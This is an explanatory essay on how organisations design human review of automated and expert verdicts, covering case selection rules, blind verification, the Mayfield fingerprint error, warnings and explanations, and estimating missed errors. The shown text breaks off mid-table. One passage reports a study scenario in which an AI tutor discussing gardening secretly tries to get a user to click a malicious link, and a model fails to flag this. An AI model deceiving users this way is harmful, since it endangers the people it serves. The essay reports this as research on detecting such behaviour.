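*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways of having students search images for a target. In the first, two students searched every image and a third settled disagreements, much as radiologists do in parts of Australia. Only 4% of the images contained a target. In the second, one student searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. This raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The students knew about the catch trials, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists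 about them.

When the target was a letter T, students given catch trials seemed to find more targets, and there was weak evidence that their sensitivity was better. In a second experiment, the targets were blurred discs that were easy to confuse with the background, like some real tumours. Catch trials again seemed to increase detection, but they almost tripled the false-alarm rate, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial of the method.

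The experiments had only seven pairs of initial searchers each, none of them radiologists, so they cannot settle the question for hospitals. But the results match what signal detection theory predicts. A searcher who is more willing to report targets will find more of them with few false alarms if they are easy to recognise once somebody looks at them, but will raise many more false alarms if they resemble harmless tissue. Catch trials can correct a criterion that is too strict, but a reviewer who cannot tell a faint tumour from normal tissue needs better evidence.

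Other remedies have mostly failed. Researchers have made people wait before answering, filmed them, and shown them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but none of these removed the low-prevalence effect. Taylor and colleagues did remove it by asking people to choose the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. A manager could similarly ask a reviewer to name the weakest point in every verdict. But somebody must then decide whether that weak point is an error, and the effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a yes-or-no question of this kind.

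An organisation can sometimes make errors more common in a reviewer's batch by grouping the hard cases together. In a batch of only the workload's hard cases, 40% of the first verdicts would be wrong, close to the 50% that most laboratory studies use as their high-prevalence condition. The reviewer would have good reason to expect errors, and the organisation would not have to pay anyone to look at fake ones.

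## Decide which cases to review

An organisation has to find its hard cases before it can group them together. If a model makes the first decisions, the usual rule is to accept those with a very high or very low score and send the cases in between to a person. This can save a lot of work, but only if most errors are in the cases sent to the person and the person can correct them.

### Chow's rule

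A rule that Chow published in 1970 sets the width of the middle band. Suppose a bank loses £50 whenever it wrongly blocks or wrongly allows a payment, and having a person check the payment costs £10. If the chance of fraud is 70%, blocking the payment without a check has a 30% chance of being wrong. The expected cost is £15, so the check is worthwhile. If the chance of fraud is 90%, the expected cost is only £5, so the bank should block the payment without a check. A check is worth its cost when the chance of fraud is between 20% and 80%.

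More generally, let p be the probability that the right answer is yes, and c the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Chow's rule is to review a case when

c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

If c is above 0.5, no case qualifies, because even tossing a coin would cost less on average than a review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which also uses c = 0.2 as an example, notes that the exact probability matters only near the edges of the band. The bank would block a payment with an 88% chance of fraud without a review, and it would do the same at 96%.

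The two kinds of error often have different costs. If missing a fraud costs £450 and blocking an honest payment costs £50, a £10 check is the cheapest option when the chance of fraud is between 2.2% and 80%. Below that range it is cheaper to let the payment through, and above it to block the payment. The bank should therefore check many payments that are very probably honest.

According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. If a model reported 95% confidence in every verdict, right or wrong, the rule would send nothing to review at c = 0.2.

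### Two thresholds and a fixed budget

Some organisations can't quantify the harm an error does but know how many cases their reviewers can handle. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses that number to choose which cases to review. The system labels every case that scores below a lower threshold negative and every case at or above an upper threshold positive, and a person reviews the rest. The organisation tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that gives the best results without sending reviewers more cases than they can handle.

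If the aim is to get as many verdicts right as possible, the value of reviewing a case is the chance that the automatic verdict is wrong, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This chance is highest when p is 0.5, so reviewers should start there and work outwards.

Other aims move the band. Muric and Minton also use F1, a measure that ignores correct "no" verdicts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The threshold that maximises F1 is half the F1 it achieves. For example, if the best possible F1 is 0.6, that threshold is 0.3, so the cases most worth reviewing are centred around 0.3 rather than 0.5.

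In a simulation of 10,000 cases, most with scores near 0 or 1, reviewing 20% of the cases produced an F1 of about 0.93, compared with about 0.88 without review. Reviewing more cases brought smaller gains because the model was less likely to be wrong about those that remained.

Muric and Minton also applied the method to a real record-matching system, and calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases under review. But they had no correct answers for these cases, so they had to assume that the system's scores were accurate. Anyone who copies the method should also check what it maximises, because the main formula counts only correct "yes" verdicts, and a system could get the highest possible value by marking every case "yes". Muric and Minton note that an organisation can count correct "no" verdicts as well.

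A more serious limit for hard cases is that the method assumes a reviewer who never errs.

### When review introduces errors

Suppose a reviewer examines the 1,000 hard cases in the invented workload without seeing the first verdicts, and the reviewer's verdict replaces the first one. The first decision-maker got 400 of these cases wrong. The result depends on the reviewer's own error rate in hard cases:

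| Reviewer's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 280 | 180 | 300 |
| 40% | 240 | 240 | 400 |
| 50% | 200 | 300 | 500 |

At 40%, the reviewer overturns 480 verdicts, which may look like useful work, but leaves as many errors as before. The only errors that remain are the reviewer's own, so the value of a review becomes

value of a review = e − t

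where e is the chance that the first verdict is wrong and t is the chance that the reviewer's verdict is wrong. Near the decision boundary, both may be close to 50%, as they would be for two species of mushroom that look identical from above.

This kind of review therefore helps only if the reviewer is better at the hard cases or has more evidence, such as a photograph of the gills. A reviewer with a better overall record can still add errors. One who made no errors in easy cases but got 45% of hard ones wrong would have an overall error rate of 4.5%, compared with the first decision-maker's 5.8%. But using that reviewer for the hard cases would increase the errors in them from 400 to 450.

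The organisation can instead investigate each disagreement further. If investigation always finds the right answer, 1,000 reviews and 480 investigations would reduce the 400 errors to 160. It could also skip the reviewer and investigate all 1,000 cases, which would remove every error. Investigating every case would cost less per error removed than reviewing first, unless an investigation cost more than about eight times as much as a review.

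### People and a model on the same questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could improve on a model's answers. The researchers used 1,586 questions on tasks such as reading long stories, searching for facts, solving science problems and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers generally took its most common answer. Three to five people from a pool of 420 also answered each question.

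The researchers used 634 of the questions to set rules for choosing between the two answers according to how confident the model and the people were. They tested these rules on the other 952:

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority of people | 49.9% |
| Model alone | 68.9% |
| Best combination | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size.

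The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have added only about nine percentage points of accuracy. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception tasks it was no better than chance, because the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time.

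Xu and colleagues then examined the questions on which the model was least confident, which the usual rule would send to a person. On the 122 they used for testing, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted individuals 28.4%. For every 100 of these questions, replacing the model's answer with one person's would have corrected about 12 errors and introduced about 21.

Another group saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before answering. They were right 38.3% of the time, about the same as the model alone. About two-thirds of their improvement came from questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model had got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

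When the model was wrong, 61% of people adopted one of its suggestions, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. However, the suggestions did not make people less accurate on those questions, and the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between the two improvements may be due to chance.

In a third arrangement, the model divided each question into smaller ones, and people helped with those where its confidence was low. This seemed to help with fact-finding, but it produced the wrong answer to all 17 low-confidence deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model's ten smaller questions covered subjects such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so human help with them could not have exposed the deception.

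The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so other pairings of people and models could give different results. Sorting cases by type might work better than sorting them by confidence. In conversations like the gardening one, people tended to catch social manipulation that the model missed, while the model caught suspicious links that people missed. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

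### When a model withholds advice

Some systems advise a person on most cases and abstain on the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how abstaining affects people's response to the advice they do receive. 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their minds.

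One group received advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would give advice only when this was likely to help, and for two of the decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers chose those two at random from the third to the sixth decisions. For the last two decisions, both groups received advice on the same basis, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option:

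| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts were the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The effect of abstention on them differed significantly from its effect on the other participants, although the fall among the others was not significant on its own.

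Abstention seems to have kept the experts from accepting advice less often over time, rather than made them accept it more often. When their first choice was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. Among experts whose AI sometimes abstained, the acceptance rate went from 61% to 67%. This second group also reported less mental effort, but that accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points in the table.

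The group that always received advice also got more recommendations to swap one good option for another, which might have annoyed the experts. Wolczynski and colleagues found no evidence of this, but the study had so few experts that it could have missed a modest effect.

The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help these people. The experiment cannot show what would happen with a model that was sometimes wrong. If a model abstains whenever it is unsure, a reviewer may reasonably conclude that its other verdicts are more reliable, and then accept its confident errors more readily.

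### Four ways to select cases

Suppose an organisation can investigate up to 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in the workload, and investigation always finds the right answer. It could choose cases by uncertainty, by stakes, by disagreement between two judges or at random:

| Selection rule | Cases investigated | Errors found | Errors left in hard cases | Errors left in easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
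| Uncertainty | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 180 |
| Stakes | 1,000 | 58 | 360 | 162 |
| Disagreement | 833 | 416 | 160 | 4 |
| Random | 1,000 | 58 | 360 | 162 |

The uncertainty row assumes that the scores identify every hard case, and the stakes row assumes that important cases are no harder than others. Selection by disagreement also requires a second judge to decide all 10,000 cases. In this example, the second judge has the same error rates as the first decision-maker.

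How well selection by uncertainty works depends on how the organisation measures uncertainty. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The model had to decide whether each change in a patient's drugs began a new line of therapy. Clinicians had already made these decisions, so the researchers could simulate review by substituting the clinicians' answers for selected patients. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of all patients still had an error:

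| How the simulation chose patients | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By clinicians' past decisions on similar cases | 44.6% |
| By perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The method based on past decisions groups similar changes of treatment and estimates how likely the model is to be wrong about each type:

chance of error = (k + 4π) / (n + 4)

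Here n is the number of similar verdicts that clinicians reviewed, k is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate. If they overturned 6 of 10 and π is 0.5, the chance of error is 8/14, or 57%.

The method worked well because the errors were concentrated in a few types of decision. Changes that involved a transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors, often because the records did not include the reason for the transplant. But the simulation treated the clinicians' answers as correct, so it did not account for errors they might introduce in such cases.

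Reviewers who select cases by uncertainty can miss confident errors. As *PairAudit* (2026) explains, if they start with the least confident verdicts and stop when the budget runs out, they never reach the rest. Suppose 200 of the workload's hard cases are misleading, with a difficulty of 80%, and the scores make them look easy. If the organisation investigated the other 800 hard cases and 200 easy ones, it would miss all 160 errors in the misleading cases and find 244 errors, instead of the 400 it would find by investigating all 1,000 hard cases.

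Selecting cases by their stakes catches the errors that would do the most harm. Suppose a wrong verdict on a payment costs the full amount. A £10,000 payment with a 2% chance of error puts £200 at risk on average, while a £100 payment with a 40% chance of error puts only £40 at risk. The organisation should investigate the larger payment first, although its verdict is much more likely to be right. The cost of investigation can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. But a reviewer who saw only large payments would never discover that the system was wrongly blocking thousands of £20 payments.

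Reviewing the cases where two judges disagree can reveal confident errors, but it misses the errors both judges share. The second judge can be a cheap model, but if it shares many of the first judge's errors, well over 164 errors may remain.

Random selection finds few errors for the effort, but it gives every case the same chance of being chosen. The sample therefore represents all cases, including those that look easy and those on which both judges agree.

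### Why some easy-looking cases need review

An organisation can combine these rules by spending most of its budget on uncertain or important cases and the rest on a random sample of the others. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a small example, in which reviewers checked a language model's decisions about clinical trial documents. They confirmed the model's decision on 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence, and on all 24 items sampled at random from the rest.

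Even with no errors in a sample of 24, the true error rate among the other items could be as high as about 12%, roughly the rate that reviewers found among the low-confidence items.

A random sample also takes time that reviewers could spend on hard cases. If the organisation in the example investigated 900 hard cases and 100 of the remaining cases, it would find about 362 errors instead of 400. In return, it could discover that some error-prone cases had scores that made them look easy. If the 200 misleading cases looked easy, 3.7% of verdicts in easy-looking cases would be wrong instead of 2%. A sample of 100 would contain about four errors instead of two, so the organisation would need to combine several batches to see the difference clearly.

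Selection matters more if the organisation uses the reviewers' verdicts to retrain its model. A model that receives corrections only for uncertain cases gets no direct evidence of its confident errors. The reviewers' verdicts on uncertain cases may also be wrong. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) simulated this with three public datasets. With correct labels, models trained on the most uncertain cases were 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than models trained on random ones. Labelling errors concentrated near the boundary reduced this advantage more than randomly placed errors did on one dataset, but not on the other two. On average, the advantage persisted even with 30% of labels wrong.

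*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a system that sorts CVs for a committee. In simulations, the committee's total effort was 82% of the pool when it labelled the most uncertain CVs first, compared with 69% when it labelled CVs at random and 65% when it labelled none. However, labelling the most uncertain CVs was the only one of four strategies that never dropped a relevant CV, while random labelling dropped 3% to 4% of the relevant CVs. A committee that most wants to avoid overlooking a good candidate might accept the extra work.

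## Decide what the reviewer sees, and when

Once an organisation has chosen a case for review, it must decide whether the reviewer sees the first verdict before reaching their own. Hiding the first verdict prevents the reviewer from deferring to it, but they may then overlook something that the first decision-maker noticed. The organisation must also decide whether to add an explanation or a warning, and how sure the reviewer must be before reversing the verdict.

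### Two procedures and what they assume

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) compares two ways of using a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In one, the radiologist studies the images without the marks, then looks at the marks and reconsiders. In the other, the radiologist sees the images and the marks together.

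For the first procedure, Strigini and colleagues describe a model called "parallel detection". The radiologist and the program both search for suspicious areas, so an area goes unexamined only if both miss it. The radiologist alone then judges whether it looks like cancer. If their failures are independent,

P(cancer missed) = mh + k(1 − mh)

where m is the chance that the program fails to mark the cancer, h is the chance that the radiologist fails to notice it unaided, and k is the chance that the radiologist examines it and wrongly dismisses it. If m is 10%, h is 20% and k is 10%, they miss about 12% of cancers, compared with 28% for the radiologist alone. The true figure would probably be higher, because faint tumours are hard for both to find.

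The model also assumes that radiologists search as carefully as before and judge a marked area as if they had found it themselves. Strigini and colleagues doubt that radiologists always do this. Looking at the images and marks together is quicker, and nothing forces radiologists to finish searching first, so the first procedure can turn into the second without anyone deciding to change it. The first look may suffer too, since people in Du-Crow and colleagues' eye-tracking study searched less of an image when they merely expected a program's help.

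The "sequential" model, which fits the second procedure, allows the marks to influence the radiologist in any way. It uses one miss rate for cancers that the program has marked and another for those it has not. Strigini and colleagues illustrate it with invented but realistic figures:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Program fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Radiologist misses a marked cancer | 14% | 40% |
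| Radiologist misses an unmarked cancer | 18% | 90% |
| Cancers missed overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

If one cancer in ten is difficult, the radiologist misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the program's failures by 90% on easy cancers would lower this only to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. The program's failures matter more on difficult cancers because the radiologist's miss rate there is 50 percentage points higher when the program doesn't mark the cancer, compared with 4 points higher on easy ones.

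The program's influence may not account for all of those 50 points. Strigini and colleagues point out that the "difficult" group may contain some very faint cancers that the program misses and radiologists would miss even without it. To measure the program's influence, an organisation would need to have radiologists read the same images without the marks.

### An experiment with faces

Software can enforce the first procedure by hiding the other verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 86 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. For some pairs, people saw the AI's verdict at once. For others, they recorded their own verdict first, saw the AI's only if it disagreed, and could then change their minds.

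Overall accuracy was about 92% when people saw the AI's verdict at once and 93% when they judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. But the published percentages imply different results for pairs that the AI got right and pairs that it got wrong:

| Share of people's verdicts that were right | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first: initial verdict | 89% | 74% |
| Judged first: final verdict | 96% | 62% |
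| Saw the AI's verdict at once | 94% | 72% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance. People accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions when they judged first, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice immediately. But the 0.9% excludes another 1.9% of decisions in which the person's initial verdict already matched the AI's wrong one. These people saw no disagreement, so they had no reason to look again. When the AI was wrong, only people who had been right were invited to reconsider. This arrangement can therefore only reduce accuracy on the AI's errors, though the size of the loss is uncertain because the AI was wrong about only nine pairs.

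A review can avoid this loss by treating the reviewer's initial verdict as final and sending every disagreement to somebody else. In this experiment, that would have meant investigating about 15% of the pairs. If the investigator always found the right answer, only the shared errors (1.9%) would have remained.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose laboratory matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested him on 6 May, according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. On 19 May, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free the next day, and the FBI later apologised.

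The prints were unusually hard to tell apart. The Inspector General explains in the chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* that up to ten details, such as places where a ridge ends or splits, were in similar positions on both men's fingers. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a database of more than 47 million people for the prints most like the one from Madrid. A search like this tends to produce cases close to the decision boundary. One expert told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had involved a computer search.

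The order of the examination made matters worse. Before the search, the first examiner had recorded seven details of the Madrid print. After he saw Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit it better. Four of the five original readings later turned out to match Daoud's print. The examiner also counted five more details that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger and were at best blurred in the Madrid print. The laboratory did not require examiners to write down what they saw in a print before comparing it with a suspect's, so nobody had to explain the changes.

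A second examiner and the head of the unit then confirmed the match, both knowing the first examiner's conclusion. A court-appointed expert agreed too. He later said that after finding eight matching details, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he also knew what the FBI had decided. All four experts wrongly declared a match, and only the first did so without knowing another expert's conclusion.

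A panel of outside experts called the later FBI examinations "tainted" by knowledge of the first conclusion. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that this knowledge had caused the error, though it thought that letting verifiers know the first conclusion could contribute to other errors. The resemblance between the prints might well have misled a verifier who didn't know the first conclusion.

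Although the laboratory's unit had made thousands of identifications, its head had not had to settle a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since 2001. That record was not very reassuring, because it could mean either that the first examiners were very careful or that the verifiers caught very little. Verifiers also had a reason to keep quiet, because a disagreement went to a supervisor who might have to decide that a colleague had made a mistake.

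On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that the print was not Mayfield's. The FBI laboratory prepared new charts to support its verdict and sent the head of the unit to Madrid to defend it. By then, the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The head of the unit admitted that the examiners might have been more sceptical if the suspect had not had this background. The Inspector General concluded that this information probably contributed to the failure to reconsider. An independent verdict is therefore of little use if the people who made the first one also decide whether to take it seriously.

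### Blind verification and the effects of context

In blind verification, the verifier does not know the first examiner's conclusion. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues published a test of how often independent fingerprint examiners make the same mistakes. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person.

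No two examiners made the same false match, so blind verification would have caught every one. It would also have caught most of the wrongly rejected matches. But there were only six false matches, too few to show how blind verifiers would handle a resemblance as close as the one in the Mayfield case.

If a laboratory sends only its declared matches for verification, every verifier can guess what the first examiner decided, even if the examiner's name and conclusion have been removed from the file. The laboratory can prevent this by mixing in pairs that the first examiner judged not to match. It can also have both examiners record the details of the crime-scene print before they see a suspect's. Doing so would have exposed the changes in the Mayfield case.

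Other information can influence an examiner in the same way as a colleague's verdict. In 2005, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues asked 27 students to compare fingerprints, sometimes after showing them disturbing crime stories and photographs. As the error curve predicts, the stories and photographs made the students more likely to declare a match when the prints were ambiguous, but had no effect when the prints clearly differed.

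In 2006, Dror and colleagues tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints they had themselves declared a match about five years earlier, but a colleague told them it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still declared a match.

The study had only five examiners and no control group. Examiners also sometimes change their minds without misleading information. When Ulery and colleagues retested examiners after about seven months, the examiners repeated only 89% of their earlier matches. But if each of the five examiners had an 11% chance of changing their verdict, the chance of four or more doing so would be less than one in a thousand.

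A second experiment by Dror and David Charlton in 2006 found a weaker effect. Six examiners changed 4 of 24 earlier decisions when given misleading information and 2 of 24 when given none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2008, Lisa Hall and Emma Player gave 70 examiners at London's Metropolitan Police an unclear print with a description of either a murder or a less serious crime. Some examiners said the description had affected them, but it made no significant difference to their conclusions. Dror objected that examiners who know they are in a study may behave differently than they do at work.

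The evidence that context sways experts is therefore weaker than the five-person study suggests. But an examiner does not need to know a suspect's religion or a colleague's conclusion to compare two prints, so a laboratory loses little by withholding that information. A radiologist, however, can use a patient's age and earlier images as evidence about whether a shadow is cancer.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

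An organisation that shows reviewers the first verdict can also show them the reasons for it, hoping they will notice bad reasons. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in June 2023, before the current generation of AI models. Participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, including surgeon and psychologist. A simple AI model suggested an answer. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model.

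The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when judging the biographies without the AI. On the easiest ones, people who saw the highlighted words accepted the AI's wrong answer less often. This benefit shrank as difficulty increased and vanished for the hardest biographies, where the highlights may even have increased over-reliance. People who saw the AI's answers, with or without highlights, agreed with the wrong ones more often than people who had no AI.

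The link between difficulty and the benefit of explanations was statistically significant for agreement with the AI, but not for accuracy. The result is based on 14 biographies, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between biographies of equal difficulty, so another set of biographies might give a different result.

More recent work also gives little reason to expect extra information about an AI's verdict to help much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In another of the face experiments, Kokje and colleagues gave 77 people the AI's similarity score for the two faces, either immediately or on request. Neither arrangement was better overall. Xu and colleagues' participants, who saw short explanations of two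 possible answers, did no better than the model alone.

A reviewer has a reason to check a verdict when the check is worth more than the time it takes:

value of a check = chance that the verdict is wrong × chance that the check exposes the error × harm of the error

Suppose 40% of verdicts are wrong and each error costs £50. A check that always exposes an error is worth £20, while one that exposes an error only a tenth of the time is worth £2. An explanation that saves the reviewer £5 of time can make the first check worthwhile if it would otherwise cost £22. It can make the second worthwhile only if that check would otherwise cost less than £7.

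This may explain why Zhang and colleagues' result differs from that of an earlier experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on harder tasks. The tasks in that experiment were mazes. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it hits a wall, so the explanation made the answer much faster to check. In a difficult biography, the highlighted words may fit two professions equally well, so reading them does not help the reviewer tell which is right.

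When a case is hard to judge, it is therefore more important to show the reviewer evidence that could prove the verdict wrong than an account of how the model reached it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, point to medical systems that supply literature references or diagrams of a patient's heart murmur, which doctors can use in their own diagnosis.

### Warnings about errors

A warning takes less effort than an explanation. Vicente and Matute tested warnings with invented tissue samples of dark and light cells. Participants decided which colour was more common, and an AI gave a verdict on each sample. The AI was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and right about all the others, so its errors were close to the decision boundary.

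In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither:

| Information about the AI | Errors on the 40% samples, with AI | Errors on the 40% samples, after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| None | 29% | 19% |

The students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the trials with the AI. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that the negative wording is better. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on the affected samples from about 30% to 17%. The warnings did not seem to make people reject the AI's correct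 advice.

The warnings may have worked by prompting people to look harder at the samples. They do not seem to have told people anything they could not have learned for themselves. After the first experiment, the uninformed students estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true figure, 17%, than the other two groups' estimates, yet the uninformed students copied more of the AI's errors.

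In a third experiment, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had no AI. The task also made it easy to act on a warning, because anyone who looked carefully could usually see which colour was more common. A warning gives someone reviewing a faint shadow no new evidence. It would be more useful if it stated the error rate for hard cases (40% in the invented workload) instead of the overall rate.

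### How sure a reviewer must be to reverse a verdict

Some reviewers can reverse any verdict they think is probably wrong, while others can reverse only those that are clearly wrong. American appeal courts, for example, generally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are "clearly erroneous". In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court held that if the evidence permits two views, a judge's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous. Video referees in football similarly correct certain decisions only when the error is "clear and obvious".

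One argument for this standard is that the first judge may have seen more than the reviewer. Suppose an appeal judge has read a transcript and is 70% sure that the trial judge was wrong to believe a witness. If trial judges are right about such witnesses 80% of the time, the formula for deference gives only a 37% chance that the trial judge was wrong. The strength of this argument depends on how much the first judge learned by being there. In a 2006 review of research on lie detection, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Watching a witness may therefore help less than courts assume.

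The other main argument is finality. People need to know when a decision is settled, and more losing parties would appeal if appeal courts readily reversed close calls. In ambiguous cases, a reversal would not correct an error anyway.

Difficult cases with a definite answer are another matter, because there the standard protects real errors. Suppose the reviewer sees the same kind of evidence as in the earlier example of subtle and obvious errors, judges probabilities accurately, and knows which cases in the workload are hard. The table compares a reviewer who reverses a verdict when it is more likely wrong than right with one who must be at least 90% sure:

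| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| First decision-maker's errors | 180 | 400 |
| Errors corrected, above 50% sure | 104 | 215 |
| Right verdicts reversed, above 50% sure | 23 | 110 |
| Errors corrected, at least 90% sure | 54 | 7 |
| Right verdicts reversed, at least 90% sure | 2 | 1 |

The stricter standard prevents nearly all wrongful reversals, but it corrects only 30% of the errors in easy cases and fewer than 2% of those in hard ones. About 520 errors remain in the workload, compared with about 390 under the looser standard. Training the reviewer to pay more attention would not help much, because the evidence in a hard case is seldom strong enough to make anyone 90% sure.

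An organisation can keep a strict standard for reversals and a looser one for seeking more evidence. In the workload, a reviewer who asked for an investigation whenever an error was more likely than not would refer about 450 cases. If investigation always found the right answer, it would correct about 320 errors without reversing any right verdicts. The FBI laboratory could have used a similar option. The Inspector General's consultants said that the profession's standards allowed an examiner to report that they could neither identify nor exclude a suspect. From such a report, investigators would have known to look for other evidence before treating Mayfield as the source of the print.

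## Measure the errors that review missed

When a reviewer misses an error, nobody records an objection, so an organisation cannot use its ordinary records to count undetected errors. It has to estimate them with a separate test, and the usual tests are least reliable for hard cases.

### Overturn rates and agreement

Suppose three organisations each review 10,000 verdicts and overturn 100 of them, giving each an overturn rate of 1%:

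| | First decision-maker's errors | Errors corrected | Right verdicts reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good first decision-maker, attentive reviewer | 110 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Weaker first decision-maker, inattentive reviewer | 580 | 100 | 0 | 480 |
| Weaker first decision-maker, reviewer who often reverses right verdicts | 580 | 50 | 50 | 580 |

The overturn rate depends on three quantities:

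overturn rate = ed + (1 − e)f

Here e is the share of first verdicts that are wrong, d is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer changes, and f is the share of right verdicts that the reviewer changes. Nobody can work out all three from the overturn rate alone.

Software companies have a similar problem with inspections, in which several people read a program or design document and list its defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes companies that compare the number of defects found with a historical average. These companies treat a high number as a sign of a poor document and a low number as a sign of a poor inspection. But a careful inspection of a very good document also produces a low number. If a company sets a minimum, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough defects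 to meet it. Reviewers might respond similarly to a target for the overturn rate.

Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. When two independent judges in the invented workload agree on a hard case, they are wrong 31% of the time. Yet *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013) reports that consistency between radiologists has become the accepted substitute for a direct measure of excellence in radiology.

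### Seeded cases

An organisation can measure a reviewer's detection rate by adding errors that it already knows about. Briand and colleagues credit Mills with introducing this method to software in 1972. He proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing, and then estimating the number of real ones:

estimated real errors = real errors found × (seeded errors / seeded errors found)

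The estimate is accurate only if seeded and real errors are equally easy to find. A reviewer who works independently in the workload catches 98% of the errors in easy cases and 60% of those in hard ones, or about 416 of the 580 errors. The table shows what the organisation would conclude from three different sets of 100 seeded errors:

| Seeded errors | Seeded errors caught | Estimated real errors | Estimated real errors missed |
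|---|---|---|---|
| All in easy cases | 98 | 425 | 9 |
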